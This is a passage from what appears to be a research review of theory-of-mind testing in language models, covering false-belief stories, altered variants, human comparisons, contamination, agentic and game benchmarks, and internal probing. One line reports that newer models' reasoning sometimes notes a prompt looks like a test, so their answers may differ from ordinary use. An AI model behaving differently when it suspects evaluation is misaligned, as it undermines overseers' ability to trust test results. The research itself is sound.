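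- It may lose track of a more complicated story, which is an auxiliary demand.

A model that misunderstands the word "transparent" may only lack some knowledge about plastic, whereas a model that doesn't connect seeing with knowing lacks part of theory of mind.

### Kosinski's reply and the stricter test

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman had picked two of Kosinski's 40 tasks and written eight true-belief stories that GPT-3.5 failed. This is a fair objection to relying on Ullman's examples alone, but they did reveal a gap in Kosinski's first set of stories. That set contained only false beliefs, so a model could pass by always predicting that the character would be mistaken.

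Kosinski's 2024 version closes this gap. Each task has a false-belief story, three closely matched true-belief stories, and reversed versions of all four. A model solves the task only if it gets all eight stories right. If each story has two possible answers, a model that guesses has a 1 in 256 chance of solving a task. A model that gets 90 per cent of the individual stories right would solve only 43 per cent of the tasks if its errors were independent.

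GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent of the tasks under this rule, so the earlier comparison with nine-year-olds had depended heavily on the lack of controls. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, which Kosinski compared to six-year-olds' performance. This comparison is rough because the children had taken other false-belief tests in earlier studies. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories by hand so that models could not have memorised them.

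Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the standard tests do not measure it in people. Ullman rejects this choice because a test can be valid for one kind of subject and not for another, as with a robot that passes the mirror test. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) replied to Kosinski in a letter titled *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* They welcome his controls but ask researchers to examine other explanations too, such as associative learning. They recommend building up evidence from many different experiments, as researchers do with animals.

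### Why GPT-4 failed the altered stories

Shapira and colleagues tested 15 models on six sets of tasks and applied Ullman's changes to Kosinski's stories systematically. On stories in which someone moves an object, GPT-4's results varied enormously:

| Version of the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original false-belief story | 97.5% |
| Someone tells the character about the move | 83.3% |
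| The question is about the person who moved the object | 68.8% |
| The containers are transparent | 0% |
| The object is on the containers instead of in them | 0% |

An older model, davinci-002, had scored 66.7 per cent with transparent containers and 71.4 per cent with the object on top. These scores don't necessarily show that it understood more about what people can see, because a model that often names the object's real location will get these altered stories right and the original false-belief stories wrong. GPT-4 may have learned the pattern of the original stories more thoroughly and wrongly applied it to the altered ones.

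Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out which step was missing. They added possible missing steps to 14 stories about transparent containers with misleading labels. Each model answered each version 20 times, choosing between the contents and the label, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| What the story states | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
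|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is see-through | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | not tested | 27% |
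| She reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so misunderstanding the word was probably not the main problem. Stating that the character looked at the container helped somewhat, but GPT-4 did well only when the story stated that she recognised the contents. The last two rows show that neither the extra length nor the mention of a mental process fully explains this improvement.

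These results are evidence against the idea that GPT-4 just repeated a familiar story, since it should then have kept choosing the label even when the character recognised the contents. But they don't rule out a failure of theory of mind. GPT-4 could use the character's knowledge once the story supplied it, but often failed to infer that knowledge from what she could see. Pi and colleagues describe this missing step as common sense, yet inferring what someone knows from what they can see is part of theory of mind. Hare and colleagues' feeding experiments tested a closely related ability in chimpanzees.

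Strachan and colleagues gave versions of the altered stories to 757 people, who also failed on half of the alterations. This challenges the assumption above that people find the stories easy. The researchers could not tell whether people and models were following the familiar plot or overlooking physical facts such as transparency. Hu and colleagues note that the models still did significantly worse than the people.

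Shapira and colleagues propose that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. The human results make this standard hard to accept, because people would not meet it. The difference between people and models on the same stories is better evidence of a weakness in the models than the models' errors alone.

### Comparing models with people on more tasks

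The altered stories were a small part of Strachan and colleagues' study. Their main battery also tested how well people and models understand irony, hints, faux pas (remarks that offend someone unintentionally), and "strange stories" involving lies and other misleading or indirect speech. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and the strange stories. People and all three main models made hardly any errors on ordinary false-belief stories, so this test could not reveal a difference between them.

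GPT-4 did worse than people only on the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 usually replied that the story did not make this clear.

The researchers then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or did not know. GPT-4 gave the expected answer every time, for this and the other faux pas stories. It could infer the likely answer but had not committed to it when first asked. Strachan and colleagues suspect that training meant to stop the model from making things up also made its answers too cautious. A strict reader might defend its first answer, because the story never states what Lisa knew.

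A model that tended to answer "didn't know" would also have passed both versions. The researchers therefore wrote new stories in which the remark suggested that the speaker knew, suggested the opposite, or gave no clue. GPT-4's answers changed accordingly. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, had done better than people on the original faux pas test, but its answers did not differ significantly between the stories that suggested the speaker knew and those that gave no clue. Its high score had probably come from a bias towards answering that the speaker didn't know.

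Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested language models on beliefs about other people's beliefs. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words each and 140 true-or-false statements about them. Half of the statements concerned facts, and the other half concerned two to six nested mental states, such as the two in "I think that you believe". The researchers collected the models' answers between February 2023 and January 2024.

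| Number of mental states | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 82% |
| All statements about mental states | 89% | 90% |

GPT-4 scored higher than people on statements with six mental states, a result Street and colleagues emphasise, but their test found that the difference was not significant. The only significant difference was on statements with five mental states, where people did better. Each level had only 14 statements, so the unexpected rises and falls in scores may partly reflect how hard those particular statements were.

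The human figures also measure the accuracy of the majority rather than the average accuracy of individuals. About 29,000 people each judged one statement, and the researchers counted the human answer to a statement as correct if most of the people who judged it were right. If each person had a 70 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 100 people would almost always be right, and the crowd would score close to 100 per cent. GPT-4 may therefore have done better than a typical person, even though it only matched the crowd.

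The factual statements help to separate theory of mind from reading comprehension. People got 97.5 per cent of these right and GPT-4 got 94 per cent, and both scored lower on the statements about mental states. Even with this control, a model could sometimes answer correctly while ignoring one of the characters, as in Wang and Wang's study.

The study also found that weaker models were sensitive to the order of the answer options. When the question ended with "true or false", Google's PaLM answered "true" 73 per cent of the time. When it ended with "false or true", this fell to 47 per cent. The order made no significant difference for GPT-4 or for people. Another Google model, LaMDA, answered "true" to everything and scored exactly 50 per cent, because half of the statements were true.

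### Contamination and training on failed items

Contamination can make a model look more capable than it is, because the model may have memorised the answers. Strachan and colleagues checked for this with new false-belief stories that kept the logic of the published ones but changed the characters, objects and places. The models did almost perfectly on these too, so they had not simply memorised the published stories.

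However, a story with new names and objects can still have a familiar plot. A model that has read many versions of the Sally-Anne test could learn that someone who leaves the room will look in the old place. It would then pass every new test with the same plot but fail after a small change, such as making the containers transparent. To rule out this kind of familiarity, researchers need stories that require the same inference from a different sequence of events.

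Outsiders usually can't check what a company has trained its model on. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on test data from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. They also found that models did best on the oldest sets of theory-of-mind tasks. Training on those tasks could explain this, but so could researchers' efforts to make each new set harder.

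Hu and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call "training away". When researchers publish the stories that a model failed, or send them to the developer's servers during the test, the developer may train the model on them. The model's score will then rise even if it has only learned more answers. Writing new stories helps only briefly, because the developer can train the model on those too. Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models whose weights are available and do not change.

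Ullman chose not to provide a program for generating altered stories, because developers could train models on its output. He acknowledged in a footnote that his paper had probably created the same problem for later researchers.

*Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) describes ExploreToM, a program that generates large numbers of new stories and questions. It uses A*, a search method that tries the most promising options first, to look for stories that are difficult for a particular model. On these stories, accuracy was as low as 9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0 per cent for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B.

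These figures show that the search can find stories that the models fail, but not how often the models fail in general. Suppose a model answers correctly on 95 per cent of 10,000 stories. It would still score zero on a test made up of only the 500 it fails. The ExploreToM paper also reports that the models were poor at tracking the state of the world in a story, so problems with beliefs do not account for all of the low scores.

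Training on the generated stories raised models' scores on established theory-of-mind tests by up to 29 percentage points. Ullman warned that this kind of improvement would be hard to interpret. The models may have learned to track beliefs better, or they may have learned more patterns that the tests share with the training stories. A test with a different kind of plot, or with no story, would help distinguish these explanations.

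### Results with newer models

By the end of 2025, the traditional written tests had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models on 8,513 items from 46 kinds of task, in Chinese and English. Models from 2023 such as Llama 2 answered between 45 and 55 per cent correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max exceeded 80 per cent. Average accuracy was close to the maximum for most questions of the types used in earlier benchmarks, but varied much more across questions of the types that Tong and colleagues added. The new tasks may have been less familiar to the models, or they may be harder.

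The models did well on emotions, desires and indirect speech, but their median accuracy on what other people perceive was only about 20 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, because every question had four possible answers. The lower score suggests that the models tended to choose particular wrong answers, or that some of the answers marked as correct are questionable.

Tong and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble taking another person's perspective. This would fit with the transparent-container tests, in which GPT-4 failed to work out what a character knew from what she could see. But some of the perception tasks also require spatial reasoning, because the model has to imagine how a scene looks from another position. Asking the model how the scene looks from the position described as its own would show how much of the difficulty is spatial.

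The researchers asked for answers without written reasoning, which affects the scores because models can often solve more problems when they reason first. They also used GPT-5.1 to write many of the items. When human annotators disagreed with its answers, the team revised or removed the item, which may have favoured GPT-5.1. Any advantage was probably small, because the open model Qwen3-235B did about as well.

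Recent models' reasoning sometimes includes remarks that a prompt looks like a test, so their answers to a classic theory-of-mind story may not reflect how they respond to an ordinary user's beliefs.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (August 2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues replaced stories with repeated games. They argue that subjects reading a story only have to judge other people, while subjects playing a game have to predict an opponent and act on the prediction. They compared 251 people with models available between August and October 2025.

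In the first game, the subject plays an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer is a program that accounts for how its choices may influence what the employee expects. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points per round, which was not significantly different from what people earned. GPT-4.1 averaged only 18.5, but this rose to 27.8 when the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before each move.

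The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths. If you often play rock, a simple opponent may learn to play paper, which you can beat by switching to scissors. A more sophisticated opponent will play rock because it expects you to switch. The researchers renamed the moves J, Q and Z because language models have biases in the ordinary game. GPT-5 adjusted to the different opponents and did better than people.

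These games are harder to pass by recalling the Sally-Anne plot, but a high score can still have more than one explanation. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash earned 14.2 points per round in the employee game, and 22.4 when it had to predict the employer's choice first. Its predictions were right less often than chance, so accurate predictions can't explain the improvement. The groups of people and models that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more. Sohail and colleagues therefore fitted mathematical models of different strategies to the players' choices, as Akam and colleagues did for the two-step task. The strategy that best fit people's choices was to anticipate how their own choices would affect the opponent.

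## Whether language models use theory of mind consistently and in action

A model can correctly answer a question about a Sally story without having a general understanding of how beliefs lead to actions. It may also have that understanding but fail to use it when it has to act. Some newer tests check for the first problem by asking many linked questions and seeing whether the model's answers are consistent. Others check for the second by giving the model a goal that it can reach only by taking account of what others know.

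### Do the answers fit together?

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, take the word "theory" seriously. On their view, someone with a theory of mind has a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions. The same model lets them predict an action from a belief and infer a belief from an action. They derive three requirements from this:

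- **Coherence:** the subject combines costs, desires and beliefs systematically when predicting actions.
- **Abstractness:** the subject applies the same model to situations that differ only on the surface.
- **Consistency:** the subject's predictions of actions and inferences about mental states come from the same model.

A subject does not have to think like a person to meet the last two requirements, so a language model could meet them with an unusual theory of mind.

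In November 2024, the researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simple scenario. Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside either container, but he has a belief about what each holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. For each of the 243 combinations of his beliefs, his tastes and the real contents, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container he would open. The real contents should not affect the answer. A rational agent opens the box unless he thinks that it holds only fruit he dislikes and that the basket holds some he likes.

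GPT-4o agreed with this agent 87 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 85 per cent that always answering "box" would have scored. But the published percentages imply that GPT-4o chose the basket in 34 of the 36 cases where this was right and in 29 of the 207 where it was wrong, so it must have been taking some account of Jason's beliefs and tastes.

The second world is a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or a mixture. Waiting replaces walking, and every case corresponds to one in the fruit world. GPT-4o agreed with the rational agent only 60 per cent of the time. Its action predictions in the two worlds correlated at 0.48, whereas those of a subject that used one abstract model for both should correlate at close to 1. By the same arithmetic as before, GPT-4o chose the later film in all 36 cases where it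 should have, and all 97 of its errors were choosing the later film when it should not have.

The two worlds are not quite equivalent. Someone who likes only apples can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch just the action half of a film and might sensibly wait for a pure action film. But this situation arises in only 18 of the 243 cases, so it explains less than a fifth of the errors. GPT-4o may also have treated the wait as less of a drawback than the researchers assumed, which wouldn't mean that it lacked a model.

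To test consistency, Muchovej and colleagues ran GPT-4o's action predictions backwards with Bayes' rule. To take invented numbers, suppose GPT-4o says Jason will walk to the basket with probability 0.9 if he thinks the box holds oranges and 0.3 if he thinks it holds apples. If the two beliefs were equally likely at first and Jason walks to the basket, the probability that he thinks the box holds oranges should be

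0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o directly what Jason believes or likes, and compared its answers with the calculated ones. In the fruit world, the correlations were close to zero or negative. They were higher in the cinema world, but still far from perfect.

Muchovej and colleagues also ran a more lenient check, which does not assume that GPT-4o follows Bayes' rule. They gave GPT-4o the mental state it had inferred from an action and tested whether it would predict that same action. They report that it did so for 78 per cent of its inferences about beliefs in the fruit world, but only 58 per cent of those about desires and 56 per cent of those about both together. In the cinema world, the figures were between 81 and 89 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, because each prediction is a choice between two actions.

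Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated. This is roughly true of desires in the fruit world but too strong for the cinema world, where most inferences led back to the right action. However, a subject with a single causal model should have scored close to 100 per cent in both worlds.

They tested no other model, and although they expected others to do similarly, they left the question open. In a related study of later models, *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models what several people in a simulated house believed about the locations of objects. They asked about the same beliefs after a prose account of events and after a structured record. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 99 per cent right in both forms, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 95 and 92 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 71 and 73 per cent. The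 change of format therefore had little effect on these models' accuracy, though it is a smaller change than replacing fruit with films.

Even Gemini was not fully consistent. At 218 points in these episodes, Yin and colleagues also asked where a particular person would go to fetch an object. At 26 of them, Gemini named the wrong place even though it described everyone's beliefs perfectly when asked separately. When they included the correct beliefs in the prompt, it made no mistakes. Gemini could evidently use a belief to predict an action, but did not always do so when the prompt left the beliefs out.

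### Right once or right every time

Language models are generally less reliable than their average scores suggest, so some of their inconsistency is not specific to theory of mind. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this reliability in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions of one problem, and each model answered every version six times.

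The main score is the probability that four answers to each version, picked at random from the six, are all correct. If c of the six answers to one version are correct, the probability for that version is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. One wrong answer reduces it from 1 to 1/3. The researchers then multiply the results for the four versions. A model with 23 correct answers out of 24 in a family therefore has an ordinary accuracy of 96 per cent but a consistency score of 33 per cent. Kosinski's rule that a model must get all eight versions of a false-belief task right is strict in the same way.

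The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but their consistency scores averaged 86 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 93 per cent of the time on a single try and scored 74 per cent for consistency. There is no comparable human score, because no one answered the same question more than once. People were right 91 per cent of the time, so many of them would also fail such a strict test.

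The pattern of errors is more informative than the size of the gap. A model that lacked the ability a family tests should fail several of its versions. But among the 12 best models, most families with any errors had them in only one version. Different models also tended to fail the same version. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version and made few errors on the other three, so something about that particular version must have made it hard.

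One failed variant is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability altogether. GPT-4's trouble with transparent containers was more serious, because Shapira and colleagues found it across a set of stories. A milder form of that error persists. Another AI model classified about 8 per cent of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' study as cases where the tested model had accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail.

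### Predicting a partner and responding to one

In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish two abilities that usually go together in people. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. Someone who notices that an opponent always plays rock will start to play paper, so psychologists can usually test people's predictions and assume they will adapt. Riemer and colleagues argue that it is unsafe to assume the same of language models.

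They had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, the reward a player misses by not playing as well as possible:

regret = (r\*<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>1</sub>) + (r\*<sub>2</sub> − r<sub>2</sub>) + … + (r\*<sub>T</sub> − r<sub>T</sub>)

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the player's reward in round t and r\*<sub>t</sub> is the reward of the best possible player. A player who always wins has a regret of 0 per round, and one who plays at random has a regret of 1.

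| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played no better than chance. Mixtral showed a similar gap between prediction and play in a cooperative game and in the prisoner's dilemma. The small version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, played much better than it could have by relying on its predictions. It may have learned which move earned points without modeling what its partner was doing. Its regret rose to 0.91 in rock-paper-scissors against a partner that reacted to its moves.

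The researchers also told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what its partner would play next, but its regret was still 0.24 per round. The model no longer needed to infer anything about its partner. It only had to choose the winning move, such as paper against rock. A poor functional score can therefore result from bad decisions unrelated to understanding others.

A good score also does not necessarily show that a player has a model of its partner's mind. A partner that always plays rock has no beliefs worth attributing to it, and a program that counts moves does very well against it. The same is true of ToMnet's random agents. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by what a player achieves and do not require such a model. Under the definition used by Muchovej and colleagues, these games would not test theory of mind.

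### Producing beliefs in others

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, made beliefs the goal of the task. In the Sally-Anne test, the subject watches Anne cause a false belief. In their version, the subject takes Anne's part and has to cause it. For example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria and the laptop in the reception, while Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room. The subject can't tell her anything but can move people and objects:

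1. Bring Olivia and the laptop into the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to the reception while she is away.

The researchers adapted the story generator ExploreToM, which tracks each character's beliefs. They started with 24 basic goals about the location of a person or object, the container an object is in, or a property such as a minibar's temperature. Some goals concern a belief about another person's belief, and either belief can be true or false. They combined up to three basic goals at a time to produce 120 goals, then set each one in five places, including a hotel and a wedding reception, to make 600 tasks. Of these, 440 required at least one false belief.

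The study compared six language models with 40 people recruited online. The models called actions by name, while the people dragged pictures of characters and objects between rooms, because people had done unexpectedly badly in a text-only pilot. Each person had to pass two practice tasks, with up to five attempts at each, before getting one attempt at each of 15 test tasks. Together, the 40 people covered all 600 test tasks.

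GPT-5 succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks with a false belief, compared with 55 per cent for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 48 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 36 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34 per cent, while two older Claude models almost always failed. When all the required beliefs were true, people succeeded about 89 per cent of the time and GPT-5 about 88 per cent, so GPT-5 outperformed people only on tasks with a false belief. Both people and models did worse as the number of goals increased, which suggests that keeping track of several goals was part of the difficulty.

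Slater and colleagues argue that GPT-5 was less robust than people because its success rate varied more between the five settings, with a variance of 0.0022 compared with 0.0001 for people. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because each setting had only 120 tasks. If every attempt were an independent draw, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.0012 for GPT-5 and 0.0019 for people. GPT-5's variance is not far above the level expected by chance, and people's is surprisingly far below it. The setting does matter somewhat, since across all the models together, tasks at the wedding reception were significantly harder and those in the hotel easier.

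GPT-5 had to produce the Sally-Anne plot itself and combine it with other goals, so recognising the plot was not enough. It could still have followed a recipe of showing the person the object, sending the person away, and then moving the object. The characters make this easier than in real life, because they always go where the subject sends them and never suspect anything. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't exclude shortcuts or show whether GPT-5 solves the tasks as people do.

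### Working with partners who know different things

Other studies require several agents to cooperate when each has only part of the information. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets 300 tasks in a simulated house. In most of them, two or three agents each know something the others do not, may enter only certain rooms, and can send only a few messages. For instance, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach it. The functional score depends on whether the house ends up in the right state. For the literal score, the researchers ask each agent at the end what another agent knows.

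On the harder half of the benchmark, none of seven models solved any task in all three of its attempts, although they answered 45 per cent of the questions about beliefs correctly. This comparison measures action more strictly than knowledge, but the gap is still large on single attempts, where the models completed between 3 and 8 per cent of the hard tasks and answered between 32 and 63 per cent of the questions.

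This pattern does not hold on the standard tasks, where Gemini Flash completed 43 per cent of the tasks but answered only 28 per cent of the questions, and GPT-5.4 scored 18 per cent on both. The difference between the standard and hard tasks probably comes partly from how Juneja and colleagues made them. A program wrote new tasks from examples, and for the hard half, 90 per cent of the examples were tasks that current models had failed to complete. This selects for failures to complete tasks but not for failures to answer questions. As with ExploreToM's difficult stories, the scores don't show how common such failures are.

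Juneja and colleagues kept a task only if agents could complete it when they all had full information. This rules out tasks that are physically impossible or too hard to navigate. Of the 40 failures they examined, 37 were coordination problems, in which agents withheld important facts until it was too late, sent messages to partners they could not reach, or asked someone to act in a room that person could not enter. But giving agents full information also removes the need to plan a few messages carefully, so this check does not show whether the agents misunderstood what their partners knew or planned poorly what to tell them.

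A much simpler game requires far less planning. A Schelling point is an option that people choose without communicating because they expect others to choose it too. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different professions and asked them to pick the same word from a list of four. For example, a tailor and a surgeon had to choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle".

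| What the players know | Expected choice |
|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | "stitches", which suits both |
| Only the tailor knows that the other is a surgeon | "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring |
| Neither knows the other's profession | "bicycle", which favours neither |

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choices almost every time in the first two situations, but had trouble in the third unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models, nearly all of them small, made the expected choice in only 20 to 30 per cent of the games in which one player knew more. They often overlooked or misstated what the other player knew. But in many games, both copies described each other's knowledge correctly and still chose different words.

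Some of the expected answers are debatable. Players can see from the list that medicine and sewing are both relevant, so two players who know nothing about each other might reasonably settle on "stitches". No people played the game, so nobody knows which word they would choose. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the ten sets of professions and words, which may have made the associations easier for it to match than for the other models.

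### A missing ability or a planning limit?

A model that fails to act on what others know may have misunderstood what they know, or understood it but planned badly. Slater and colleagues could partly separate these explanations because every task had a question-and-answer version. A program wrote a story in which the goal comes about, and the model answered a question about each part of it, such as where Olivia thinks the laptop is. The model passed only if every answer was right. The table shows the results for the 440 tasks with false beliefs.

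| Model | Passed both versions | Passed only the questions | Passed only by acting | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 132 | 238 | 16 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 134 | 222 | 26 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 | 172 | 26 | 59 |
| GPT-5 | 276 | 62 | 74 | 28 |

Gemini did better than GPT-5 on the questions, with 370 passes to GPT-5's 338, but succeeded less than half as often when it had to act. In 238 tasks, it could say what everyone believed at the end of a suitable story but could not bring about that situation. A planning limit is the more likely explanation for these failures, because Gemini had to think of the events itself, put them in the right order, and avoid undoing one goal while working on the next.

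GPT-5 has 74 tasks in the "passed only by acting" column. There would be hardly any if acting were just answering questions plus an extra difficulty. The model failed to act successfully on 27 per cent of the tasks whose questions it had failed, and on 20 per cent of all the tasks, so its answers were a poor guide to how it would act. Slater and colleagues suggest that training as an agent may have made GPT-5 better at tasks that require acting. Acting may also be easier because the model can choose a simple plan that it is able to follow, whereas the questions are about a sequence of events that the program chose. Either way, failing the questions did not mean that GPT-5 was unable to work with the beliefs involved.

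Yin and colleagues used a more direct method. They gave the model the correct beliefs and checked whether it then succeeded. In one of their tasks, five people need to schedule five meetings, but some people don't know that certain calendar entries have become fixed. The model has to propose the best schedule according to one person's possibly outdated information. The next table gives percentages.

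| Model | Beliefs worked out correctly | Best schedule found | Best schedule found when given the beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93 | 81 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 69 | 81 |

Adding everyone's beliefs to the prompt did not help GPT-6.1 Sol, so its remaining errors probably came from the scheduling itself. Claude did better when the prompt contained the beliefs, even though it could state them perfectly when asked. Some of its errors must therefore have come from not working out or not using the beliefs while scheduling. Its other errors remained even when the beliefs were supplied.

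The household tasks allowed the same comparison over long episodes. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B completed 55 per cent of them on its own and 75 per cent with the beliefs supplied, so tracking beliefs had been an obstacle. When given the beliefs, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B could almost always predict where someone would look, but it completed at most 5 per cent of the tasks with or without the beliefs. In most episodes it kept exploring the house and never gave anyone a job to do.

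The gap between knowing people's mental states and using that knowledge also appears in conversation. *DialToM* (2026) compares how well models infer the mental states of people in a dialogue with how well they forecast the dialogue's course from those states. All 14 models were significantly better at inference, although the difference was unusually small for Gemini 3 Pro.

Supplying an agent with its partner's belief helps with more than planning. Supplying the belief, or asking about it, also spares the agent from having to notice that the belief matters, which is arguably part of theory of mind. In ordinary life, people decide whether to tell a colleague something without first being asked what the colleague knows. An agent in *EnactToM* that doesn't tell its partner where a cabinet is may still be able to report, if asked, that the partner doesn't know.

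## What happens inside networks that pass false-belief tests

A language model may say that Sally will look in the basket because it has memorised the plot of the Sally-Anne test, because it tracks what people believe, or because it has a general way of separating old facts from new ones. Researchers can detect a memorised plot by altering the story. But the other two mechanisms may produce the same answers to every story, so researchers also examine the activity inside the network.

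Most of this research is on transformers. A transformer divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn updates these lists, and components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model's answer depends on the list at the last token, so any information it uses from the story has to reach that list.

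### Reading information and changing it

Probing means training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a fact from a network's activity. If x is the activity of one attention head, a typical probe estimates the probability that the fact is true as

P(true) = σ(w · x + b).

Training adjusts the weights w and the number b, and σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. If the probe is accurate on new stories, the head's activity contains the information, much as ToMnet's character lists contained the agents' favourite objects.

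The network may not use this information, though. You can judge a car's speed from its engine noise, but muffling the engine won't slow the car. To find out, researchers have to change the network's internal activity and measure how its output changes, which is called a causal intervention. They can set part of the activity to zero (ablation), push it in a chosen direction (steering), or replace it with activity from a different story (patching).

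*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) shows that probing and intervention can give very different results. The researchers gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In one model, a probe at the colour word could be used to determine with perfect accuracy whether the colour belonged to Anna's belief or to reality. But the part of the activity there that controlled the model's answer did not encode this distinction. When the researchers trained an intervention to change answers about Anna's belief, it changed answers about reality almost as strongly.

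The choice between belief and reality happened later, at the end of the question. When Steele and colleagues removed a small part of the activity there, one model's accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96 per cent to zero. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference. This control matters because a flexible enough search can find changes that produce the desired answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

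### Early evidence of decodable beliefs

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used both methods on two models with about 7 billion weights each. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or does not. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains and trained probes to read whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

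Noor's belief is harder to decode. The statement "The pitcher contains almond milk" agrees with her belief if she saw the swap and conflicts with it if she did not, and the reverse is true for oat milk. Neither the statement nor what Noor saw is enough on its own to predict the answer, so a linear probe can succeed only if the network has already combined them. In Mistral-7B, probes could decode whether the statement was true in reality from many attention heads. They could decode whether the character believed it from only a small group of heads in the middle layers, with an accuracy above 80 per cent.

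Yet when Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral on such stories, it got only 33 per cent of the false-belief questions right. Some heads contained the information, but most of the answers did not reflect it. The researchers then steered the activity in directions taken from the probes. The last column of the table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the model answered both versions correctly.

| Model and direction | True belief | False belief | Both |
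|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no steering | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, towards "true for the character, false in reality" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, no steering | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, towards "true for the character, false in reality" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering along the direction that best revealed the character's belief did not improve Mistral's answers. The combined direction improved them considerably, but with it DeepSeek gained 27 points on false beliefs, lost 10 on true ones and hardly improved on both together. Steering may only have made DeepSeek more likely to answer that a character is mistaken.

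The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which models' representations of other people's beliefs shifted with irrelevant changes to the prompt, while their representations of the facts stayed fairly stable. The fragility seen in models' answers to altered stories may therefore also be present in their internal representations of beliefs.

### How a model looks up what a character believes

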